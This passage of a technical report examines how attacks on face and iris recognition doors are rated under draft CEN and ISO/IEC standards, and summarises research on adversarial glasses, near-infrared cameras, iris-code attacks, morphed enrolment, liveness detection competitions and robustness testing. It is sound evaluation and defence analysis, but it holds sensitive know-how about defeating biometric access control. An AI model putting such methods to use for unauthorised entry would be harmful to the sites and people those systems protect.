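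CEN/TS 18099 covers only injection attacks. Wearing adversarial glasses at a door is a presentation attack. Under the March draft, evaluators should calculate the attack potential of presentation attacks according to ISO/IEC 19989-1 and its companion part on presentation attacks. The editors renamed two of their factors to bring them closer to the annex in ISO/IEC 19989-1. Factors with similar names may still have different weights, so each score should be reported with the document used to calculate it.

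### Scoring a pair of glasses

Suppose an expert took between one and five working weeks to develop the contractor's glasses, using a terminal sold only to installers. The expert needed no vendor secrets and got the materials from a stationery shop. At the door, a layman can put the glasses on and walk in within an hour. The attack is harder if someone watches the entrance by video and usable pictures of the victim are difficult to get.

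| Factor | Identification | Exploitation, simple case | Exploitation, harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the victim's biometric | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Scrutiny during the attack | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Subtotal | 13 | 0 | 7 |

The simple case totals 13, which is Basic. The harder one totals 20 and just reaches Enhanced Basic.

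The 4 points for the victim's biometric need to be justified. CEN lists an ordinary picture of a face as "easy", because an attacker can find one on social media without meeting the victim. "Moderate" means repeated captures under some control, perhaps by tricking the victim. ISO/IEC 19989-1 likewise requires evaluators to consider how hard it is to hide a face. An evaluator could justify the 4 points if the attack needed pictures from a special camera, or in a pose that nobody posts online. Otherwise the harder case drops to 16 points and is rated Basic again.

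An attack can also earn points here if the attacker must resemble the victim, which the draft counts as a difficulty in obtaining the biometric. That seems fair when a contractor has to pass as one named employee. If the system compares her with all 500 enrolled people, she needs to resemble only one of them, and the difficulty largely disappears. It also disappears if an enrolled insider wants to let her in, because he will pose for any picture she needs. The "difficult" level, worth 8 points, is for biometrics that can be captured only with the victim's full cooperation, which the insider gives her.

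The 3 points for scrutiny depend on the site, not the terminal. If the person watching the video goes home at six, the harder case scores 17 after that, and the contractor will come then. The same terminal may therefore need different grades at two doors of one building.

Evaluators could dispute even the zero scores for exploitation. If the contractor must adjust the glasses because she doesn't know the door's threshold, access becomes "moderate" and adds 2 points. If she needs an evening at the door instead of an hour, that adds 3 more. The draft describes access during exploitation as "easy" when there is no limit on attempts and "moderate" when someone has switched the limit off, so an attack that works within an active limit fits neither description.

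### The cheapest attack sets the grade

Tekampe and colleagues point out that one attack can have many scores. For example, a layman might take weeks to make a fake finger that a proficient attacker could make in a day. They recommend rating every useful combination of factors and keeping the lowest total, since an attacker will take the easiest route.

Suppose an expert could develop an attack in two days, a skilled person in six and a layman in twenty. Under the European weights, time and expertise together give 7 points for the expert, 5 for the skilled person and 6 for the layman. The skilled person's 5 points count because they are the lowest total, even though the expert is faster and the layman is less qualified.

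A product is likewise graded by its easiest successful attack. If a laboratory finds five attacks rated at 45, 38, 31, 26 and 13 points, the last one determines the grade, and blocking the other four would not raise it. Under the January 2024 draft of CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a product fails if any successful attack is graded at or below the evaluation level. Successful attacks above that level count only as residual risk, so a product evaluated at the Substantial level can pass even if the laboratory succeeded with an attack graded High.

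The grade names are easy to misread. An attack graded Basic has succeeded, and under the pass rule the product it defeated would fail even at the Basic level. A buyer who sees "Basic" on a data sheet could easily think the product withstands basic attacks. The number and a description of the attack are harder to misunderstand.

The grade reflects the attack that took the least effort among those the laboratory found. For a Substantial evaluation, ISO/IEC's 2025 draft allows 25 person-days for everything, including the paperwork, and requires at least ten kinds of fake input. Even with no paperwork, that leaves an average of at most two and a half person-days for each kind. A laboratory can't develop an attack that takes 25 days within this limit, so it has to use one it prepared earlier or leave that attack untested. A high grade may therefore mean that the product is strong, or only that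 nobody has yet spent a month trying to defeat it.

### Reliability has no column of its own

In the CEN and ISO/IEC drafts, an attack counts as a vulnerability after it has worked twice, once to identify it and once to exploit it. This rule suits a reliable "golden fake" better than an erratic attack. If an attack succeeds on 5% of independent tries, a laboratory that tries it ten times has about a 9% chance of seeing at least two successes, and one that tries it 100 times has a 96% chance. Whether the attack affects the grade at all therefore depends on how many times the laboratory tries it.

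The score also doesn't record for whom the attack works, although Sharif and colleagues' glasses worked reliably for some pairs of wearer and target and not at all for others. Whether a laboratory finds an attack to rate can therefore depend on which pair it tests. Tekampe and colleagues at least let the number of tries affect the rating. The European scale adds points for on-site time and tuning, which only partly reflect the number of tries.

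### Where the factors overlap

A reviewer whose comments are marked "BSI" in the March draft (probably Germany's information security office, though Britain's standards body has the same initials) doubted that time and expertise scale properly together, because skill saves time. The reviewer also noted that the definition of access to the product takes the attacker's equipment into account, although equipment already has its own factor, and asked why knowledge scores again in exploitation if the first attacker passes on all the necessary knowledge in a script.

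These overlaps always make the product look stronger, because counting a difficulty twice raises the attack's total. Taking the smallest of several totals corrects this only if those totals don't all include the same double count.

The reviewer also questioned the draft's definitions. The draft describes an expert as someone with expertise in a field "or equipment" linked to the attack, which the reviewer read as making anyone with a special tool an expert. Standard equipment is "affordable", but an attacker can order an excellent mask from a commercial service without owning the machines that made it. The product under attack is "easy" to get at a "reasonable price", and the reviewer asked whether that includes an Apple Vision Pro headset at about $3,500, or $6,000 imported to Europe, for someone who wants to defeat its iris recognition. The reviewer thought a determined attacker would not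 care about the price.

Disagreements of this size can easily change a grade. A second laboratory might assess the same 13-point glasses but choose the neighbouring level for each of the three factors that scored points. If it thinks a skilled person could do the work in under a week with a terminal that anyone can buy, the total is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and the attack is too easy to have a rating. If it thinks the work would take several kinds of expert more than 25 days, with a terminal that only approved users can get, the total is 10 + 7 + 4 = 21, which is Enhanced Basic.

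The scale still has an advantage over an expert's overall impression, because the laboratory must write down each assumption. If a grade depends on 2 points for a terminal "not available to individuals", for example, the site owner can see this and check whether the terminal is sold second-hand.

### When secrecy earns points

Under the March draft, the protection a vendor gives a piece of information determines its class, so vendors have some influence over the score. If a laboratory uses the design of the recognition network to build an attack, and the vendor guards that design as "critical", the attack gains 6 points. This would raise the glasses from 13 points to 19, one short of Enhanced Basic.

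But the contractor may not need the vendor's documents if the product contains a public network such as ArcFace, or one close enough to it. Tong and colleagues' tests showed that eyeglass frames work far better against a network the attacker knows. When a vendor has built on public components, the 6 points are only for the secret of which components it used, and the contractor has few to try.

An evaluator who follows the smallest-total rule has to attempt the attack both with the vendor's documents and with public substitutes. If the substitutes work, the attack scores zero for knowledge, however carefully the vendor guards the documents. An evaluator who tries only the vendor's documents gives the product credit for secrecy without testing whether the attack needs the secret information. Vendors have little reason to ask for the attempt with public substitutes, because it takes more laboratory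 time and may fail if there isn't enough.

### Queries, computing time and money

Researchers who attack networks rarely measure effort in points. They often count queries, but the count is a poor measure of effort unless we also know where the queries take place. The table converts the query counts of three searches from the research on forehead patches and coloured light into time, first on a service or purchased copy that answers ten queries a second, then at a door where each try takes ten seconds. The last column gives the points for the time at the door, counted in eight-hour working days.

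| Search | Queries | At 10 per second | At 10 seconds each | Points at the door, identification / exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, tint for a fixed picture | 76 | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 0/0 |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues, forehead patch | About 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3/6 |
| Cao and colleagues, tint for varying views | 24,315 | 41 minutes | 68 hours | 6/8 |

The door column gives lower bounds, because doors can limit attempts and don't reveal match scores. On a copy, all three searches take under an hour and score zero, so a high query count protects a door only if the attacker can't get a copy to query. Where terminals are on sale, the attacker can buy one, and the difference between 76 and 24,315 queries hardly matters.

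The scale doesn't handle computing time well. The draft counts working days because testing laboratories will apply the method, and it has no entry for a program that runs unattended. If a search takes an hour to set up and then runs for a week on a rented machine, one evaluator might enter an hour (0 points) and another a week (3 points). The machine presumably counts as standard equipment, since anyone with a credit card can rent one.

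The scale has no separate factor for money. It accounts for price only through words such as "affordable" and "fairly expensive", which are enough to separate a 22-cent printed frame from a custom-built fake camera. At the lower end, it can't distinguish between attacks that differ a hundredfold in price. Sharif and colleagues' frames and Cao and colleagues' lamp and tripod, which cost under $38, both count as standard equipment and score zero.

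For a site owner, the cost of each successful entry may be more informative. If finding the attack costs *I*, the attacker uses it successfully at *n* doors, each try costs *c*, and each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then the average cost per entry is

$$\frac{I}{n} + \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose an attack takes 160 hours to find, and each try then takes an hour and has an even chance of success. Getting through a door takes two tries on average, so attacking a single door takes 160 + 2 = 162 hours. If 100 doors use the same terminal, the average falls to 1.6 + 2 = 3.6 hours per door. The European scale gives the attack the same total in both cases because it adds the scores for identification and exploitation regardless of the number of targets. A high identification score is therefore reassuring only if the terminal is uncommon.

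The March draft has a placeholder for an eighth factor, replicability, which might address this. Its editors had been considering weights of 0, 3 and 6, but wanted to discuss 0, −3 and −6 instead. With negative weights, an attack that anyone can repeat would lose points. If the contractor's glasses were rated at the most repeatable level, their score would fall from 13 to 7, which is below Basic. CEN/TS 18099 has no separate replicability heading.

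### How a rating ages

The CEN and ISO/IEC drafts include a note that the level of an attack can change over time. In practice it usually falls. Suppose a student publishes the program that designed the glasses, with instructions. A skilled hobbyist can now prepare a pair in an afternoon, and installers' terminals have begun to appear at auctions. The identification score drops from 13 points to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The attack was rated Basic when the certificate was issued, but it now scores too low to be rated, even though the door is the same.

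Exploitation points stay valid longer than identification points because they measure what each new attacker still has to do on site. In the harder case, they account for 7 of the 20 points. Those 7 would remain even if publication reduced the identification points to zero, provided that someone was still watching the entrance. An attack with 20 identification points and no exploitation points has the same total, but its rating will become outdated much faster. The European rule uses only the total to determine the grade, so the reader of a certificate has to ask for the subtotals.

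Better tools have the same effect as published code, and so would AI systems that write the attack program for someone who couldn't write it. If such a system let a skilled person do in under a week what had taken an expert nearly five weeks, the glasses would score 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 instead of 13. Any such reduction in effort would be limited to the first phase, since a person still has to stand in front of the camera. A laboratory could measure the reduction by giving the task to people of known skill, with and without the tools. Ratings by specialists who already know how to build the attack won't show it.

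The scale also changes. CEN's January 2024 draft still shows its edits, and in what appears to be the older version, 11 to 15 points was Basic, 16 to 20 Enhanced Basic, 21 to 25 Moderate/Substantial, and 26 or more High. The weights also differed: a hard-to-get biometric scored 4 in identification and 0 in exploitation, an overseen attack scored 5 in exploitation, and a test sample without its limit on attempts scored 3. If that sample is treated as "moderate" access, the harder version of the glasses attack would have scored 6 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 23, or Moderate/Substantial. On the scale two months later, the same attack scored 20, or Enhanced Basic.

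Further changes are likely. CEN approved CEN/TS 18099 in October 2024 for provisional use, with an initial validity of three years, and is due to ask its members for comments after two. France's standards body, AFNOR, proposed the international version to the other national bodies in ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). ISO also lists ISO/IEC 19989-1 as due for revision. An "Enhanced Basic" rating from 2024 may soon be impossible to compare with one from 2027 unless the laboratory recorded the points for each factor and the edition of the scale, which would let others rescore the attack.

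## What changes with near-infrared cameras and iris recognition?

Many access terminals photograph people in near-infrared light, whose wavelengths are slightly too long for the eye to see. The terminal lights the person with its own near-infrared lamp, so it works in a dark corridor without dazzling anyone, and its pictures look much the same day and night. Sunlight also contains near-infrared, so an outdoor terminal benefits less. Iris readers use the same kind of lamp because they need near-infrared light to read brown eyes.

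Near-infrared images record one brightness value per pixel instead of three colour values, so some attacks that work on colour cameras fail. Cao and colleagues' coloured lamp let the attacker adjust three numbers, but with a near-infrared camera she could adjust only brightness, and only if her lamp emitted near-infrared light. A red and green pattern looks uniformly grey if both inks reflect the same amount of near-infrared. Phone screens emit very little near-infrared, so a photograph shown on one tends to appear dark in the image.

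### Patterned glasses in the dark

A 224-by-224-pixel image holds 150,528 values in colour but only 50,176 in near-infrared. Attacks might be harder in near-infrared because the attacker has fewer values to adjust and the network receives less varied images. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) tested this hypothesis with printed eyeglass frames, a method similar to the one Sharif and other colleagues used in visible light in 2016.

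The glasses frames covered 8% of the picture, and the attackers had full knowledge of the networks. Each network compared a near-infrared picture with a gallery of ordinary photographs, one per person, and named the person whose photograph was most similar. The full gallery held 358 people from a public dataset and the three people who played the attackers. Those three wore the glasses in a dark room with near-infrared lamps around the camera. For each network, each wearer was photographed ten times while trying to impersonate one randomly chosen target.

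| Network | Success on a computer | Success when worn | Photographs named as the target, out of 10, for each wearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | 91% | 100% | 10, 10, 10 |
| LightCNN-DVG | 91% | 97% | 9, 10, 10 |
| LightCNN-DVG, 100 people enrolled | 95% | 67% | 0, 10, 10 |
| LightCNN-DVG, 10 people enrolled | 99% | 77% | 10, 10, 3 |
| LightCNN-Rob | 53% | 37% | 10, 0, 1 |
| ResNeSt | 89% | 90% | 10, 7, 10 |

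Over all 18 pairings, the glasses succeeded in 78% of photographs. The 2016 glasses averaged 68% over six pairings when the network had to name somebody. This is strong evidence that glasses can still fool a network without colour, but the networks and wearers were different, so it doesn't show that near-infrared is easier to fool. For dodging, the worn glasses succeeded in 93% to 100% of photographs.

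The terminal's lamp may even help the attacker. It makes the lighting at the door nearly the same as in her rehearsals, so her pattern has to work across fewer changes in lighting. Printing is also simpler, because Cohen and Sharif needed only shades of grey rather than colours, and the printed greys appeared in the camera's picture in a roughly predictable way.

LightCNN-Rob was the only network with a defence. Cohen and Sharif had trained it further on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles, a method meant to protect against attacks that use worn objects. The defence greatly lowered the average success rate for impersonation, but one of the three attackers still succeeded in every photograph.

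Attackers without access to the target network did much worse. Glasses made for one LightCNN network let the wearer impersonate the target in 0% to 37% of photographs when tested on another. These networks are closely related, because the researchers trained LightCNN further to make LightCNN-DVG, and trained that further to make LightCNN-Rob. No impersonation succeeded when glasses made for a LightCNN network were tested on ResNeSt, which has a different design, or the reverse. Cohen and Sharif had not tried to make the attacks transfer between networks, and they expect that established techniques for doing so would raise these rates.

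The experiment had no acceptance threshold and no liveness check, both of which a door would have. The network always named the most similar person, however low the similarity. The reported "margin" is the gap between the wearer's similarity to the target and to their own photograph, so it does not show whether a strict threshold would have refused both. Requiring a minimum confidence had made the 2016 glasses less successful. On the other hand, part of the search went towards making the wearer less similar to everyone else in the gallery, which is unnecessary at a door with cards, where only similarity to the cardholder counts.

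Cohen and Sharif mention Apple's Face ID and Windows Hello as widely used near-infrared systems but tested neither. They suggest having a person check that nobody is wearing anything on their face, but concede that this is expensive. At a staffed entrance, asking everyone to take their glasses off would be cheaper.

### How an iris becomes a string of bits

Iris recognition relies on the fine texture of the ring around the pupil. Many systems still compute their record of it with fixed mathematical filters instead of a trained network. Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, describe the usual steps:

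1. Segmentation software finds two boundaries, one between the pupil and the iris and the other between the iris and the white of the eye.
2. It makes a mask that marks which pixels to ignore because an eyelid, an eyelash or a reflection covers the iris.
3. It unwraps the ring into a rectangle.
4. It runs filters over the rectangle. Each filter is a small patch of waves that responds to texture of a particular scale.
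5. It converts each response into bits, recording where the texture falls within the wave but not how strong the response is, because the strength depends on the lighting.
6. It compares the resulting "iris code" with the stored one.

Unwrapping makes the code independent of how wide the pupil is. If *P(θ)* is the point on the inner boundary in direction *θ*, and *Q(θ)* the point on the outer one, the software samples the picture at

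$$(1-r)\,P(\theta) + r\,Q(\theta), \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

so that *r* = 0.5 is always halfway across the ring. If the person tilts their head, the rectangle only shifts sideways, and the software can try several shifts and keep the best match.

The comparison uses the Hamming distance, the share of usable bits that differ. If *A* and *B* are the two codes, and *mᵢ* is 1 where both pictures show that part of the iris and 0 elsewhere, then

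$$HD(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,|A_i - B_i|}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here is an invented example with 12 bits, in which an eyelid covers the last two:

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Usable | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

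Bits 3 and 8 differ, so the distance is 2/10 = 0.20. Bit 11 also differs, but it doesn't count. Soleymani and colleagues accept a match up to a distance of 0.32, which they say gives a false match rate of about one in a million, so the system would accept this eye. Two strangers' codes differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would.

Real codes are much longer. OSIRIS, an open-source program that Soleymani and colleagues used, unwraps the iris into a picture of 64 by 512 pixels, applies six filters and produces 196,608 bits. Many of these bits repeat the same information, because neighbouring parts of an iris resemble each other and the filters overlap. If all the bits were independent, two strangers' codes would practically never come within 0.32 of each other. About 170 independent bits would give a false match rate of one in a million at that threshold.

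That is still an excellent rate. At a door that doesn't use cards and has 500 people enrolled, a stranger would have about a 0.05% chance of matching somebody, compared with 4.9% at a rate of 1 in 10,000. As with faces, though, the rate applies only to strangers who present their own eyes.

### Where an attack on the iris can enter

The software discards everything outside the ring of the iris, which includes nearly everything a person can wear on their face. Patterned glasses could still mislead the segmentation step, which has to find the ring in the whole image. If it draws the boundaries in the wrong place, the iris code is scrambled and its distance to every stored record rises towards 0.5. This would help someone avoid being matched to a watchlist, but it wouldn't get them through a door that opens only on a match.

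A bad mask could be more dangerous. In the 12-bit example, if each of the ten usable bits had an even chance of matching, a stranger would have a 17% chance of differing in three or fewer and being accepted. A reader that compares whatever part of the iris is visible therefore becomes less secure as an attacker covers more of her eye, unless it requires a minimum visible area or a closer match when fewer bits are available.

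To attack the texture itself, a program must calculate which way to change each pixel. The conversion into bits hides this, because a small change to a pixel usually changes no bits. Soleymani and colleagues avoided the problem by training a neural network to imitate OSIRIS. On ordinary pictures, the network's codes differed from those of OSIRIS in less than 2% of cases. They then used the network to alter iris pictures step by step until the codes came close to those of other people, and tested this on 3,040 pictures from 231 people.

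They report success rates for many combinations of step size and number of steps. Multiplying the two gives the largest change that any pixel could have undergone, which allows a rough comparison with research on faces:

| Largest possible change per pixel, out of 255 | Impersonation success |
|---|---|
| 5 levels | 2–4% |
| 8 levels | 7–11% |
| 13 levels | 36–50% |
| 25 levels | 83–95% |

This attack usually failed when limited to changes of 8 levels, the limit in many face studies, but nearly always worked with 25. Iris codes can therefore be vulnerable to adversarial noise even when fixed filters produce them. Some newer iris systems replace the filters with a network trained much like ArcFace. An attacker who had such a network could calculate the changes directly, without building an imitation.

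Soleymani and colleagues also tried a system that compares only 1,024 of the bits. An attacker who didn't know which bits were compared could still succeed, but she had to change the picture about twice as much on average as one who knew, which made the attack more visible.

These results fall far short of showing that the attack would work on a door's iris reader. The program altered the unwrapped rectangle, which exists only inside the reader's software, and an attacker who can write to that part of the memory could insert the victim's code instead. As the paper describes the final comparison, the altered picture's code came from the imitation network, not from OSIRIS. Nobody printed an altered picture or showed one to a camera, although the paper's conclusion calls the examples "physical".

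Enrolling a doctored picture is a more practical way to use it. *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training* (2023) cites morphed (blended) irises that succeeded more than 90% of the time against two recognition methods. This test also used image files. A clerk at the enrolment desk might notice that a morphed face looks odd, but people don't recognise each other by iris texture, so enrolment staff need to take the iris picture themselves rather than accept one that the applicant supplies.

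### Prints, lenses and artificial eyes

An attacker with a good picture of the victim's iris may not need to compute anything, because she can present a copy on paper, on a screen, on a contact lens or in an artificial eye. According to Soleymani and colleagues, artificial eyes have succeeded but take a lot of time and expertise.

A shop-bought patterned contact lens covers the wearer's iris with a texture that matches nobody on the staff list, so it helps with dodging but not with impersonation. However, if an insider wore the lenses to enrol, the stored code would partly describe the lenses, and a friend who borrowed them might be accepted as the insider. How well this would work is uncertain, since a lens turns on the eye and leaves some of the iris visible, but checking for lenses at enrolment takes little effort.

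Most of the evidence on detecting such objects comes from LivDet-Iris, a series of public competitions that began in 2013. The table takes the best entries for the early years from *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) and adds those from *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020).

| Competition | Attacks in the test | Attacks missed | Genuine eyes refused |
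|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Prints and lenses of known types | 5.72% | 28.56% |
| 2015 | Prints and lenses of known types | 5.48% | 1.68% |
| 2017 | Prints and lenses of known types | 0.94% | 0.59% |
| 2017 | Prints and lenses of unknown types | 3.64% | 23.80% |
| 2017 | Pictures from a different sensor | 14.71% | 3.36% |
| 2020 | Five types, including screens, artificial eyes and the eyes of dead people | 59.10% | 0.46% |

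Between 2017 and 2020, the LivDet-Iris organisers added attacks that were new to the software; the software itself did not get worse. The 2020 winner refused very few genuine eyes but missed most attacks. The 2023 competition used 13,332 samples of eight types. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2023) reports that the winner's error, averaged over missed attacks and refused genuine eyes, was 37.31%, while random guessing would give 50%.

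The headline result was much better in the latest round, in 2025. Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025) reports that software from the German company Dermalog was 99.99% accurate in detecting attacks with modern patterned lenses. The organisers concluded that current methods can detect such lenses, but that two other tasks are still difficult for the industry. One used attacks that a payment company had seen or expected, including prints, e-book readers and doll eyes, and the other used morphed irises.

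Another part of the 2025 competition was closer to an audit. The International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) describes it as systematic testing of whole recognition systems, with physical artefacts presented to their sensors. Only Dermalog took part, so the results will be little help to a site owner who wants to compare products.

In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) measured how much attack detection depends on whether the software was trained on that type of attack. A standard network trained on every type missed 0.68% of attacks at a setting that refused 1% of genuine eyes. When they left one type out of the training at a time and tested the network on that type, it missed 78% on average. They also tried to improve the network by training it to focus on the places where people had looked when inspecting the same pictures.

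| Type left out of the training | Missed, ordinary training | Missed, training guided by people's gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Print of an eye wearing a patterned lens | 23% | 39% |
| Print of an ordinary eye | 55% | 19% |
| Eye of a dead person | 83% | 89% |
| Patterned contact lens | 92% | 86% |
| Diseased eye | 94% | 90% |
| Computer-generated iris | 98% | 84% |
| Artificial eye | 99% | 63% |

The network probably did best on prints of eyes with lenses because its training still included both prints and lenses. Following people's gaze reduced the average to 67% but made two types harder to detect. Large general-purpose image networks didn't solve the problem either. DINOv2, for example, missed over 90% of ordinary prints when the training had left them out. Software that flags everything unfamiliar will also turn away people with eye conditions, even though a diseased eye is not an attack.

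These figures are consistent with Dermalog's result on lenses, which presumably came from software trained on many lenses. But they suggest that such a result may be of very little use in predicting how software will handle an object outside its training data. Lenses also change, and one of the questions IAPR set for the 2025 competition was how well software trained on older datasets handles newer lenses.

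To open the door, an object has to pass the liveness check and also reproduce the victim's iris texture closely enough to come within the matching threshold. The image tests measure only whether the software can tell a copy from a living eye, so their rates of missed attacks don't show how often an attacker would get in. A doll's eye that passes as living, for example, still matches nobody enrolled.

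### Is an iris harder to attack than a face?

An iris pattern is usually harder for an outsider to obtain than a face. The former contractor can find her victim's face on social media, but a holiday photograph rarely shows enough of the iris, especially if the iris is brown and the camera recorded only visible light. She would need a sharp near-infrared picture taken at close range, and an evaluator using the draft European scale could reasonably add points for the difficulty of getting one.

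An attacker might also steal the iris pattern. India's Aadhaar identity system holds records of over 1.3 billion people, including pictures of both irises, according to Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*. Stolen iris codes are less useful than pictures because a code leaves out much of the image. Soleymani and colleagues describe rebuilding a natural-looking iris from a code as very complex. But at a threshold of 0.32, a rebuilt iris can match even if nearly a third of the usable bits are wrong.

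A stolen iris image also stays useful to an attacker for longer than a stolen face image. Jain and colleagues cite studies in which the time between two iris pictures had no significant effect on recognition, whereas face recognition gets worse as people age. This stability means fewer refusals and less re-enrolment for the system's owner, but a copy of someone's iris made today may still work in many years. The victim can replace the stolen iris only by enrolling the other eye.

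Reproducing the pattern is harder too. An iris is about 12 mm across, so each of the 512 samples that OSIRIS takes around its outer edge covers roughly 0.07 mm. An office printer at 600 dots per inch prints fewer than two dots in that distance, and it needs several to make a shade of grey. The filters smooth over the finest detail and the threshold allows many errors, so a copy can match without getting every sample right. Even so, a contact lens gives an attacker a much smaller area to work with than a pair of glasses does.

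People have to bring an eye close to the iris reader's camera and open it properly, since, as Jain and colleagues note, eyelids, eyelashes and strong reflections can make recognition fail. The reader's narrow working range helps the system's owner because it limits where an attacker can hold a printed iris image, although at an unattended door she can take her time positioning it.

For the rest of the comparison, there is little physical evidence on iris recognition. Volunteers have worn adversarial glasses, patches and paint in front of face cameras, and their success rates, though limited as evidence, give an auditor a starting point. None of the iris experiments described here presented a computed pattern to a working reader. The evidence on printed irises and contact lenses is better, but most of it comes from testing the liveness check alone on image files. To find out how often a copied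 iris opens a particular door, an auditor will have to make copies, with the consent of the people enrolled, and try them on that reader.

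## How is robustness tested, and what does a passed test prove?

Laboratories can test robustness by attacking the system or by proving mathematically that certain attacks can't succeed, and these give different kinds of evidence. If an auditor makes ten copies of an enrolled iris and none opens the door, the auditor knows only that those ten copies fail, and a more skilled attacker might still make one that works.

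Suppose a laboratory has 100 photographs of strangers, each claiming to be somebody on the staff list, and a stated set of changes Δ that an attacker can make. Let *V* be the share of photographs for which at least one change in Δ would open the lock. If the laboratory's attacks succeed on a share *a*, and it can prove that no change in Δ works for a share *c*, then

$$a \;\le\; V \;\le\; 1-c$$

With successful attacks on 30 photographs, proofs for 45 and neither for the other 25, *V* is between 30% and 55%. Attacks alone can't establish an upper limit, so if a laboratory only attacks and every attack fails, *V* could still be anything from 0% to 100%. Both limits apply only to the changes in Δ, so if Δ contains only faint noise, the result doesn't cover patterned glasses.

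### Searching with full access to the network

In a white-box test, the vendor gives the laboratory the network, and a program searches for changes that raise the similarity score. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the program works out whether to raise or lower each pixel value, moves it by a small amount α, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range:

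$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\Delta}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, S(f(p+\delta_t),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here Π pulls the change back into Δ. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, used PGD on 200 pairs of different people that a face verification system had correctly rejected. The system then accepted 82.5% of them, although no pixel value changed by more than about 1.3 levels out of 255. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, succeeded on 72%. The system's threshold was lax and accepted about 8% of unaltered pairs of different people, so a system with a strict threshold would be harder to attack.

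The attack could still have been stronger. The program took only seven steps, each one-seventh of the permitted change, so a pixel value that first moved in the wrong direction could not reach the opposite limit. Evaluators more often use 20 to 200 steps, according to *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025). In an audit, a weak search like this would make the network look more robust than it is.

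Some simple checks can reveal a broken search. More steps shouldn't make the attack less successful, and a search that follows the gradient should beat random noise of the same size. If the laboratory keeps raising the limit on how much the attack can change a photograph, the attack should eventually work on nearly every one. When a network passes the main test but the attack fails these checks, the network probably passed because of a fault in the laboratory's program.

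### Searching with queries alone

If the vendor won't share the network, the laboratory can run a black-box test. It submits pictures, records the system's outputs and keeps the changes that bring the attack closer to success. Many programs use genetic algorithms, which combine the best candidates from one round to make those for the next.

A failed search for an adversarial input shows only that this method found none with the queries it was allowed and the type of output it received. It might succeed with ten times as many queries, and an attacker who has a copy of the network doesn't need to query the system. The laboratory should therefore ask for the similarity scores and have the limit on attempts switched off, even if the door system reveals no scores and locks after five failures. An attacker who buys a terminal may be able to get the scores and remove the limit.

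*RobFR* (2020) was an early attempt to make robustness tests comparable, and *FACESEC* followed a year later. *RobFR* tested 15 ordinary face networks, 9 networks with defences and 2 commercial services, and concluded that the commercial services did not perform acceptably. The products have presumably changed, but the result shows that a laboratory can test a closed commercial system without the vendor's help.

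### RobFace, a ready-made set of altered pictures

White-box searches are slow and take skill to set up. Zhang and Sun's alternative, RobFace, is a fixed set of altered face pictures that a laboratory can run through any system, much like an ordinary accuracy test. It relies on attacks that work against one network also working against others.

For printed glasses, they built it as follows:

1. They took 6,000 pairs of face photographs and used one network to calculate about 100 versions of the glasses for each, from harmless to very effective. This gave about 600,000 candidates.
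2. They measured how well five networks resisted a full PGD attack.
3. A genetic algorithm selected 2,334 candidates on which the five networks' scores followed their PGD results as closely as possible.

They did the same for seven other kinds of change, including face masks, faint noise, lighting, pose and age. A system's score is the share of altered pairs it still judges correctly. Running one set takes about 0.3% of the time PGD needs. For FaceNet, that meant 25 seconds on average instead of nearly three hours.

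Across all the networks, including the five used to select the pictures, the correlation between RobFace scores and PGD results ranged from 0.90 to 0.99, depending on the kind of change. For the three networks that Zhang and Sun held back, the correlation averaged 0.95. With only three networks, unrelated scores would correlate that strongly by chance about one time in ten, although seeing the result for several kinds of change strengthens the evidence.

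Two sets of scores can also correlate perfectly when their values are far apart. For example, three networks might resist PGD on 10%, 20% and 30% of pictures but score 60%, 70% and 80% on the RobFace test set. RobFace can therefore help a buyer rank products, but its score doesn't estimate how often an attack would fail. The ranking also depends on the attack. One network was among the most robust to changes of pose and the least robust to glasses.

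Zhang and Sun also showed that training on a public test set can inflate a network's score. After they trained a network on the RobFace pictures, its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. When they selected a new set from the candidates with a different random seed, the score fell to 0.52. They suggest that the training made the network somewhat more robust, which is plausible. But the same method produced both sets, so part of the remaining gain may also be familiarity. Since the code is public, a vendor could generate its own candidates and train on those. An auditor would do better to prepare new pictures on networks that the vendor doesn't know about.

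### The 2025 face recognition challenge

The International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) hosted a competition that tested defences on pictures the entrants had never seen. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tracks, one for detecting altered pictures and one for recognising faces correctly despite the alterations. Entrants received training pictures altered by ten attack methods. The private test had 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks, made with four methods in total. Tremoço and colleagues call these methods unseen, but one of them, PI-FGSM, was among the ten training methods.

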